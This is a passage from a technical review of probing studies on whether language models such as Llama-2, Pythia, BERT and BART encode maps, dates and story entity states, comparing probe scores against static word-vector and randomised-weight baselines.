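It is less certain how much training adds, because the widest margins come from comparisons with weak baselines. In AlphaZero, the penalty limited the probes on the raw board, and in Sokoban the baseline for the agent's plans was given only part of the grid. When the baseline had the whole scene, the trained network did slightly better on timed moves in Sokoban, clearly better on MPI3D, and worse on the other three image datasets. The edits and the improvement while the agent stood still are therefore stronger evidence of a learned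 plan in Sokoban than the gap between 0.95 and 0.52.

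## Places and dates: Llama-2 compared with static word vectors

For place names, an untrained network is an easy baseline to beat because its activations can reflect only the spelling. Static word vectors are a harder baseline because they are learned from which words appear near each other, and the words that tend to appear near "Nairobi" in ordinary text differ from those near "Toronto".

### The claim

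Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places, people and events through the networks and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted ridge regression probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights:

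minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A contains the activations, with one row per name. Y contains the true coordinates or years, W contains the probe's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-validation on the training names determines λ.

The world list has 39,585 places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The list of historical figures has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. Four further lists cover places in the United States, sites in New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines. These are the linear probes' R² values on held-out names:

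| Llama-2 | World | US | New York | Death years | Release dates | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

MLP probes did at most slightly better than linear probes and sometimes worse. The linear scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether language models learn a huge collection of superficial statistics or coherent models of what the text describes. They took their results as evidence for the second hypothesis and concluded that the networks have "basic ingredients of a world model".

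Some of the place names include information about where the place is. About a quarter of the names in the world list originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the token for the state directly, but the state is still in the input, and attention can carry that information to the last token.

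### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the network has a separate direction in its activations for each country, and a place's activations contain the direction of the country it is in. If these directions are nearly at right angles to one another, a linear probe can give each one the latitude of its country as a weight:

predicted latitude = Σ latitude(c) × (1 if the place is in country c, otherwise 0)

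This puts every place at the centre of its country. The network would then contain only a list of countries, and the probe would have learned the map from the coordinates in its training data.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The error was about 0.07 when the country was in the training data and 0.16 to 0.17 when it was not. Plots showed that the probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the network had learned the features itself, while the probe had memorised how to convert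 them into degrees. They added that a hierarchy of labels that cross country borders could also explain the result.

A predictor that put each place at a random location on the right continent would have a proximity error of about 0.12. This is a rough estimate based on Barenholtz's counts of places per continent in the same dataset, and it assumes that, on average, half of the continent's other places would land closer. The probes did worse than this on held-out countries, so the test does not distinguish a map from a list of continents.

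Leaving out a century raised the error of the probes for death years by less than 0.01, but a missing century usually has training examples on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate. In New York, country labels are useless because all the sites are in one city. Leaving out a borough raised the error there from 0.26–0.33 to 0.43–0.47, which is close to chance. Many of these sites are obscure, so the networks' training text may have contained little about them.

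A further test left out one kind of place at a time, such as natural landmarks. For the largest network, the average error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, so the network does not use entirely separate directions for cities and lakes. However, a city and a lake in the same country would share a country label anyway.

### Earlier maps from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark did not fit probes to static word vectors for the entries in their own lists. They wrote that earlier studies of word statistics had covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

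The oldest of these studies, *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), used latent semantic analysis to turn each word in three American newspapers into a vector of 300 numbers, based on the paragraphs it appeared in. It then arranged 50 US cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close together. One axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other correlated with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. The map was poor, but it came entirely from the text, without a probe trained on coordinates. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh later predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word counts in the *Lord of the Rings* novels, as described in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024).

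The description does not fit *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), which Gurnee and Tegmark cite. Gupta and colleagues used Word2Vec vectors for 1,645 cities and trained a simple regression to predict facts about them. For cities outside the training data, the distances between predicted locations correlated at 0.88 with the true distances. For countries, the correlation was only 0.49.

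Gupta, Boleda and colleagues also predicted hundreds of other facts about countries. They predicted telephone calling codes well because these follow geography. For example, two-digit codes beginning with 2 are African. They predicted ISO numeric country codes, which are roughly alphabetical, no better than by guessing the mean. A probe can thus predict a number accurately from vectors that contain only information about the region the number depends on.

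In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared Word2Vec with early language models on 3,527 cities. They measured how much each probe reduced the average error in kilometres, relative to the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for BERT-large and 36% for GPT-2. With an MLP probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that these language models contained limited geographical information, not much more than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the models were too small, since the largest had 345 million weights.

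### How word counts take the shape of a map

It may seem odd that counts of neighbouring words should yield coordinates at all, let alone linearly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain it mathematically. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j the frequencies of the two words. Their measure of association is

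M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Models such as Word2Vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and these numbers, suitably scaled, are the components of the word vectors.

Now suppose that each word in a group has a position x, such as a year, and that the association between two words depends only on the distance between their positions. Karkada and colleagues found that for months and years it falls off roughly exponentially:

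M_ij ≈ exp(−|x_i − x_j| / σ)

The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves along x. For months, the slowest waves form a circle because December leads back to January. A range of years doesn't wrap around, so its slowest wave can be close to half a cycle, rising from one end of the range to the other.

A linear probe can recover position almost perfectly from that single wave. If x runs evenly from −1 to 1 and the wave is sin(πx/2), the best linear prediction of x from the wave has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.99. Adding faster waves makes the prediction more precise. Actual scores are lower because real places are unevenly spaced and their associations are noisy, but the example shows that a nearly perfect R² can come from pairwise word counts alone.

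Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. When the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, the shapes remained at moderate vector lengths. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, each of which helps to place the months. A follow-up, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), extends the theory to other symmetries and tests it on the names of celestial objects, using word vectors trained on four astronomy books totaling only 131,000 tokens.

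According to this theory, superficial statistics reflect the structure of the world, so a network that learned only those statistics would still contain a rough map of it. This weakens the distinction between learning superficial statistics and learning a coherent model of the world.

### The same places and people in word vectors

Barenholtz ran the comparison that the original study lacked. He took the study's released places and historical figures, kept its train-test split, and fitted ridge probes to three sets of static word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. For places, R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For death years, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, in the same order.

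He also probed the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on the names that GloVe covers. Scores for places are written as latitude / longitude.

| Representation | Places | Death years |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia, layer 0, last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia, layer 0, all tokens averaged | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
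| Pythia, selected layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2, layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2, layer 0, all tokens averaged | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2, selected layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

More than half of Llama-2's score on places is therefore available without any processing of the name. Even the embedding of the last token, which may be only part of a word, predicts about half the variance. For people, the last token is less informative, perhaps because it is often just the end of a surname, but averaging the embeddings over the whole name raises the score to the level of the static vectors.

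The layers still add a good deal. Llama-2's lead over GloVe on the same items is 0.28 to 0.41, depending on the target, and it doesn't come from joining up the pieces of a name, because averaging them at layer 0 closes little of the gap. Nor does it come from the greater length of Llama-2's vectors. When Barenholtz compressed its activations to 300 dimensions, the length of the static vectors, the scores fell only to 0.86 and 0.87 for places and 0.76 for death years. (A test that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers is the subject of the next section.)

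Differences in training text may account for some of Llama-2's lead over GloVe. GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens, Pythia on 300 billion and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2 does so much better than Pythia because it was trained on more text. Training static vectors on Llama-2's text would help to show whether this also explains its lead over GloVe.

Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's coordinates, to find out what the probe could be using. The names of places further east are more similar to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of places further west are more similar to the names of American universities. The names of southern places are more similar to "dengue" and "madagascar". The correlations for individual words go up to 0.45.

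Country names matter most. Removing the directions they span from the GloVe vectors lowered R² by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, compared with 0.032 and 0.055 for matched sets of random words. Most of the signal remained, which we would expect if many words each carry a little of it, as in the experiment with the months.

The same baseline, averaged word vectors, also accounts for much of the evidence that language models represent feelings. It separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. It also assigned 41 to 51% of stories written without naming the emotion to the correct one of 12 emotions.

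### Vectors for entities instead of words

GloVe has only one vector for "Paris", whether the name means the French capital, the city in Texas or a person. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, a static model that learns vectors for Wikipedia's entities as well as for words, so the two cities have separate vectors. The next table covers only the items that have entity vectors, which are 89% of the places and 63% of the figures.

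| Representation | Places, R² | Median error, km | Death years, R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
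| Llama-2 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Switching from word vectors to entity vectors within the same static model closes between half and two-thirds of the gap to Llama-2 on coordinates, and nearly nine-tenths on death years. The remaining gap is 0.11 on coordinates (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24) and within the margin of error on death years.

The static vectors look worse by median error than by R². Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so an error of 90 degrees counts 81 times as much as one of 10 degrees. Pythia's probe must place most names fairly accurately and a few very badly, while the probe on the entity vectors is moderately wrong almost everywhere. Comparing only R² would miss this advantage of the language model.

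The entity vectors also have advantages that the language models do not. Someone has already determined which Paris the name refers to, whereas a language model's input doesn't specify this when the name is ambiguous. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that one fixed vector of word associations is enough for most of the probe's score once the entity is known. Places with an entity vector are also easier for every method, and Llama-2's R² is only about 0.70 on places without one.

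### How much a country or a century explains

To find out what a high R² on these lists requires, Barenholtz then built a predictor that takes each place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any network's in either study. A predictor given the century of each person's death has an R² of 1.00.

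The figure for centuries follows from the spread of death years. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with roughly 450 for the whole list, so the variance within centuries is about (29/450)², or 0.4%, of the total. A representation could therefore have an almost perfect R² without containing any information about the order of deaths within a century.

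So the country-label probe that worried Gurnee and Tegmark could have scored higher than any of their probes did on the world list. This mainly reflects the dataset. The networks may contain more than country labels, but R² on this list is barely sensitive to any finer geographic detail.

Correlation within groups is a more sensitive measure. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. For latitude, the correlations were 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, they were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within continents, Llama-2's correlation for latitude was 0.80, but the predictor that receives the true country reached 0.92. For order within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.12 on the full list.

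He also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards any order within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of the gain must come from correcting places that the probe had put in the wrong country, so the detail within countries may still be useful. But mistakes about the country lowered R² more than any such detail raised it.

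### Removing what the two kinds of vector share

Barenholtz tested whether Llama-2 and the static vectors reach their scores in the same way by fitting a linear map from the static vectors to Llama-2's activations and subtracting everything the map could predict. This removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but Llama-2's R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. R² hardly changed when Barenholtz removed as much variance along random directions or repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names.

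The probe on Llama-2 seems to rely mostly on information that the static vectors also contain, though the country information in both kinds of vector could alone explain the drop. When Barenholtz subtracted only what a linear map could predict from the place's country, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

He then trained new probes on what remained and measured the correlation within groups again:

| Activations | Llama-2, within countries | Pythia, within countries | Llama-2, within centuries |
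|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Country or century removed | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Static structure removed as well | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Random directions removed instead | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.13 |

For places, the correlations rose when a new probe was trained after differences between countries were removed. Training a probe on the whole world puts little weight on the order of places within countries, because that order accounts for only 3 to 4% of the variance. The new probe finds directions that order places from north to south and from west to east within many countries at once. Country labels cannot produce this ordering, and static structure accounts for only a small part of it, so this is the closest the comparison comes to showing a map.

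It still falls short of one, because the correlation pools all countries, and large ones, where places are far apart, count the most. A network that encoded only which state each American place is in would do well on it, and many of the names include the state. A fair comparison would also require running the same new probes on static vectors. The death years leave nothing to explain, because their order within centuries was weak to begin with and nearly vanished along with the static structure.

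### Whole continents held out

Continent labels alone are enough to pass the test with held-out countries, so Barenholtz held out whole continents instead. For death years, he divided the list into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. The table compares the resulting R² with the R² from an ordinary random split.

| Representation | Places, random split | Places, continent held out | Death years, random split | Death years, period held out |
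|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Every probe did worse on unseen continents than always guessing the mean. Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees with the Americas held out, compared with 8 degrees in the random split. The entity vectors also failed, scoring −0.03 / −0.68 for places and −0.27 for death years.

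The probes for death years failed mainly at the two ends of the timeline. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. The error was 97 to 133 years for the three periods in between, about the same as the 101 years in the random split. GloVe's errors in those periods were also close to its usual 174 years, so interpolating across a gap does not require a language model.

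Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, saw the same pattern with a simpler method. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. On news articles from 2020 to 2025, the ranking worked for texts dated between the early and late ones, but not for texts outside that range. They attribute this to changing news topics, not to a general representation of time.

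For places, Feuerstein and colleagues used only two pairs of names per direction and got correlations of 0.94 with longitude and 0.80 with latitude. The method could hardly have learned the map itself from so few examples. It could still be picking up word associations, though, and they did not test it on static vectors.

A network could also contain a map even if a probe fails on unseen continents. If the network stored places as points on a globe, longitude would not be a linear function of their position, so a linear probe trained on one side of the globe could be badly wrong on the other, even if the globe were accurate. The failure does rule out a single linear scale of latitude and longitude that a probe can learn on four continents and apply to the fifth.

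### Larger models and the use of the map

The largest language model in Barenholtz's comparison has 7 billion weights, and he notes that larger ones may contain more than coarse sorting. Between the smallest and the largest Llama-2, R² rises by only 0.03 on the world list, but from 0.22 to 0.36 for New York, where all the detail is local. Larger models might therefore be better at ordering places within countries, where the smaller ones are weakest.

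Godey and colleagues probed many families of language models on the same world list and found that R² rose steadily with model size, with even very small models yielding recognisable maps. To test whether the gain came only from longer vectors, they joined each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy gives the probe no new features to combine. Compressing the longer vectors, as Barenholtz did, is a better control.

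Newer models also identify countries much more accurately than cities when answering questions. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched coordinates to the right country in 96.5% of cases but to the right city in only 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. This pattern could come from stored country labels, but a slightly imprecise map would also produce it.

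These comparisons don't show whether a network uses the information that a probe reads, but Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that it does. They looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's and found several whose activity follows latitude, longitude or date. When they fixed one such "time neuron" at different values, Llama-2's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared changed. When they switched off a "space neuron", predictions worsened most in passages about the climate of tropical places.

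These neurons affect the output, but that doesn't show whether Llama-2 represents places with a map or through word associations. The activation of a neuron that responds to tropical climates would also correlate with latitude, and climate words are among those that help a probe read latitude from GloVe.

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a more direct test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map puts several North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis argues that if the network relied on that map, it should give wrong distances for those cities, and he would bet heavily that it does not. Correct distances would not be conclusive, since the error may be in the probe rather than the network. A stronger test would shift a city's representation along the probe's directions, as researchers did with the discs in Othello,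 and then ask the network about the city's distances and neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark altered only single neurons.

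## Places again: real token embeddings passed through random layers

On place names, a probe on Llama-2's token embeddings alone gets more than half the score of a probe on the best layer. To find out what the layers add, we need a baseline with the same embeddings, such as a randomised-block network, which randomises only the layers' weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this comparison for place names as an example of a more general test.

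The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. The paper's remedy for neural networks is to repeat the whole analysis on copies that cannot have learned anything, to see what it finds.

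### How the test works

The researcher probes the trained network and notes the score, then makes B copies with randomised weights and trains a new probe on each, with the same items and settings. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or 0.0099, which occurs when no copy matches the trained network. If four copies match it, p is 5/101, or 0.0495, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five match it, p is 0.059.

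The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it would come first by chance once in 101 times. With n copies, that chance is 1/(n + 1). Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048, and they take little compute because they need no training.

The null hypothesis is that the trained network is just another random draw. Hardly anyone believes that about a language model, so a small p-value is not much of a discovery. The test is more informative when it fails to distinguish a trained network from random ones.

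### The result for places

The places experiment used the language model Pythia-160M and Gurnee and Tegmark's world list of places. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of each name and fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the places in turn. They repeated this with 100 copies of the model with randomised blocks.

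R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings and about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference had grown to about 25 standard deviations. None of 100 scores can lie more than 10 standard deviations from their mean, so none of the 100 random copies can have matched the trained network there, which gives p = 0.0099.

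The test is uninformative at layer 0. All 100 copies have the trained embeddings, so they all tie with the trained network and p is 101/101, or 1. The paper instead compares the embeddings with random guessing, and they score about 100 standard deviations above it.

A lead of 25 standard deviations sounds enormous, but it can go with a small gain in R². The Z-score is

Z = (trained score − mean score of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' scores

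and the denominator measures only how much the score changes from one random draw to the next. That is very little. The copies share their embeddings, the place names and the coordinates, and each layer has so many random weights that their quirks largely average out. If the standard deviation were 0.002, a Z of 25 would mean a gain of 0.05 in R². If it were 0.004, the gain would be 0.10. Z tells us that luck in drawing the random weights cannot explain the gap, and almost nothing about how wide the gap is.

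The paper concludes that the network eventually learns to encode space beyond the geometry already in its embeddings. To support this, the trained layers have to score above 0.45, the score of the embeddings themselves, and not just above the random copies' 0.38. A network whose layers passed the embeddings on unchanged would beat the random copies by 0.07 without making location any easier to read.

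They do in the larger models that Barenholtz probed, by about 0.2 to 0.3. He did not run random blocks on those models, so the two kinds of evidence come from different models. The slight gain in Pythia-160M may reflect its size more than a general property of language models.

The averaging also matters because it gives the probe the whole name at every layer, including layer 0, so the layers don't need to combine the tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark read the activations at the last token, so attention had to bring in the rest of the name. With the last token, even random layers might raise the score at first, because their nearly uniform attention would mix in the earlier tokens. If so, the random copies would be a stronger baseline relative to the embeddings, which would be easy to check.

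### Why random layers make a good embedding harder to read

The paper doesn't explain the fall from 0.45 to 0.38. The random layers must have made location harder for a linear probe to extract without erasing the name, since different inputs almost surely remain distinguishable after passing through them.

Each layer adds a vector to the one it receives, so the embedding is still there in the sum. What a random layer adds also depends on the name, but in a way that has nothing to do with geography. Both have to share the same 768 numbers, and the probe can only partly tell them apart. Suppose the best direction in the embeddings predicts latitude with an R² of 0.45, and the random layers add unrelated variation equal to 18% of the variance along that direction. R² then falls to

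0.45 / 1.18 ≈ 0.38

which is the observed drop. This is a simplification, because the probe can shift to a slightly better direction, but it shows that a modest amount of interference is enough. In terms of errors the damage is also modest. The probe's root-mean-square error grows by the square root of 0.62/0.55, or about 6%.

Random layers can also help a probe, as in the simulation where Kutluozen and colleagues recovered two numbers from random features. When they plotted that random network's activations, the flat square of data points had become a saddle. This didn't hurt the probe because, with 1,024 activations and only two things varying, the curvature mostly ran in directions the probe didn't need. Place names vary in far more than two ways, and a transformer's layers don't add dimensions to hold the curvature. Random features also have less to add here, because location is already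 partly linear in the trained embeddings.

Attention may add to the damage. Nearly uniform attention gives extra weight to the first tokens of a name, and the first word of "Lake Victoria" or "Mount Kenya" is less informative than the second.

The size of the drop must also depend on the scale of the random weights. With very small weights, the layers would add almost nothing and the score would stay near 0.45. With very large weights, the layers' output would far outweigh the embeddings. The paper describes the block weights only as randomised, so 0.38 is best taken as the result of one way of randomising them.

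Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and got a result consistent with this. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised versions features at every depth responded to only one or a few. Random layers seem to preserve information about the tokens without computing much from it.

### Sentiment and parts of speech

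Two further experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* use BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once. The first used linear probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the averaged activations. It used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained network with 100 random reinitialisations. Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

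An average of random activations still retains traces of words such as "awful" and "superb", so a probe can learn from labelled reviews which words go with a positive or negative review.

BERT's layers may still add something. Each probe had 900 training sentences and 768 activations per sentence, so it could have fitted almost any labels, and its accuracy on new sentences would be noisy for every network. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, and it might well have been significant with a larger set of reviews.

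The other experiment labelled each word's part of speech in 500 sentences of news text. Only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain plenty of grammatical information, since identifying the word is enough to get most labels right, as with Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. The middle layers presumably do better on words such as "run", whose part of speech depends on the sentence.

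| Task | Network | Random copies | Trained layers that beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Reinitialised | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | Reinitialised | Middle layers |
| Coordinates of a place | Pythia-160M | Embeddings kept, blocks randomised | Later layers, by about 25 standard deviations |

In all three tasks, a probe can recover much of the answer from the words alone. The paper notes that a task whose answer is not linearly readable from the tokens would make a useful contrast. Predicting the colours of Othello discs would be one such task.

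### Redrawing the weights or shuffling them

The choice of what to randomise decides what a win over the random copies means.

| Randomisation | What survives | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at their starting values | The architecture; each token still has its own vector | Word associations, the scale of the trained weights, their arrangement |
| All weights redrawn to match each matrix's mean and variance | As above, plus the typical size of the weights | Word associations, unusually large weights, the arrangement |
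| Only the blocks redrawn | The trained embeddings with their word associations | Whatever the layers learned |
| All weights shuffled within each matrix | Every trained value, including the very large ones | Word associations and the arrangement |
| Only the blocks shuffled | The trained embeddings and every trained value | The arrangement of the layers' weights |

Randomising the embeddings makes the baseline much easier to beat for anything that depends on the meaning of words. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 groups of related words, such as animals or professions, in the signs of single activations. They detected 0, 0 and 11 of the groups in randomly initialised versions of three language models. In the trained embeddings of the same models, with no layers applied, they detected all 175 for two models and 163 of 171 for the other. If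 the full trained network had been compared only with a fully random one, we would have attributed to the layers structure that is already in the embeddings.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used a ridge probe to predict the coordinates of Manhattan intersections. The probe's R² was 0.988 on the trained network, and on a randomly initialised one it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Training clearly improved the predictions, but again this baseline doesn't show whether the improvement came from the layers or the embeddings. Testing a network with the trained embeddings and re-randomised transformer blocks would separate the two.

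The doubt is much weaker when the input is a board and the answer has to be computed from it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a probe on Leela, a strong chess program that receives the current position. The probe predicted the destination of the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy. The test positions were puzzles that Leela solves, so the 92% figure does not apply to ordinary positions. Still, initialising the random weights differently is unlikely to close a gap of 77 percentage points.

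The scale of the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks with weights randomly redrawn to match the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained network more closely than networks with its starting weights did, especially in the larger models. An untrained network may therefore be the weaker baseline.

Researchers who compare neural networks with brains already use shuffled weights. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* describes permuting the weights within each matrix of the trained models and repeating the same analyses on the permuted models. One variant in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* moves whole learned filters around without changing them, so the next layer receives each filter's output in the wrong place. Another variant scrambles everything in the layer.

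*Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* directly compares shuffling weights with redrawing them, using data from V2, an area of the visual cortex. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter fit the brain data slightly better than random weights did, but still poorly, so the distribution of the weights helped only a little. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* suggests the same for image classifiers, where shuffling only among a single neuron's weights did as much damage as shuffling across the whole layer.

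Few studies of world state seem to have tried the shuffled-weight baseline. The Othello, chess and street studies all used random weights, and the places experiment randomised the blocks. For place names, the strictest version would keep Pythia's embeddings and shuffle the weights of its blocks. If the score after the last layer then stayed near 0.45 instead of falling to 0.38, the distribution of the trained weights would explain part of the trained layers' lead, and the lead of 25 standard deviations would shrink.

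## Entities in text: beakers, rooms and objects

The contents of a box in a story, unlike a city's location, come from the text itself, and later sentences can change them. But a story usually begins by describing the starting state in plain words, and much of it may still hold at the end.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5, language models with 139 and 220 million weights. Both have an encoder that reads the whole text and a decoder that writes a continuation. The encoder's attention lets each word draw on later words as well as earlier ones, so the vectors for the opening sentence can reflect events described after it, which is impossible in the game networks.

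The texts came from Alchemy and TextWorld. In Alchemy, people wrote instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers, and the researchers added a description of the starting contents before the instructions. TextWorld generates text games in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The researchers fine-tuned both networks to predict what comes next in these texts, then froze them and trained linear probes on the encoder's output.

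### What the probe reads

Suppose an Alchemy text begins with 2 units of green in the first beaker, 1 of yellow in the second and 1 of red in the third. The instructions are then to pour the third beaker into the first and mix. At the end, the first beaker holds 3 units of brown, the second still holds 1 of yellow, and the third is empty.

To find the state of the second beaker, the probe averages the activations at the eight tokens of its opening description, "the second beaker has 1 yellow,". It applies a learned linear map to the average a and compares the result with a vector for each possible answer:

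answer = the amount and colour that maximise e(amount, colour) · (Wa + b)

The same encoder produces the answer vectors e by reading each candidate answer as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 1 yellow". For the second beaker, the probe reads tokens from text that matches the right answer almost word for word. For the other two beakers, the probe reads tokens that describe contents no longer there, and the text never states the right answer.

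A predictor that always repeats the starting contents would get the second beaker right and the other two wrong. Over the whole dataset, this no-change baseline is right for 62.7% of beakers.

The format of the candidate answers also affects the score. When Li, Nye and Andreas encoded them as lists of numbers instead of sentences, and trained a small network to convert the lists into vectors, BART's score fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, well below the no-change baseline. Some of the original score may therefore come from matching a sentence with a nearly identical one.

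In TextWorld, the probe averages the activations over every mention of an entity, then classifies propositions such as "the chest is locked" or "the key is in the chest" as true, false or unknown. Propositions can be unknown because the player may not have explored every room.

### One beaker or all seven

The entity score is the percentage of entities (in TextWorld, also pairs of entities) for which the probe gets every proposition right. The whole-state score is the percentage of texts for which it gets everything right. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

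| Network or baseline | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained only | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
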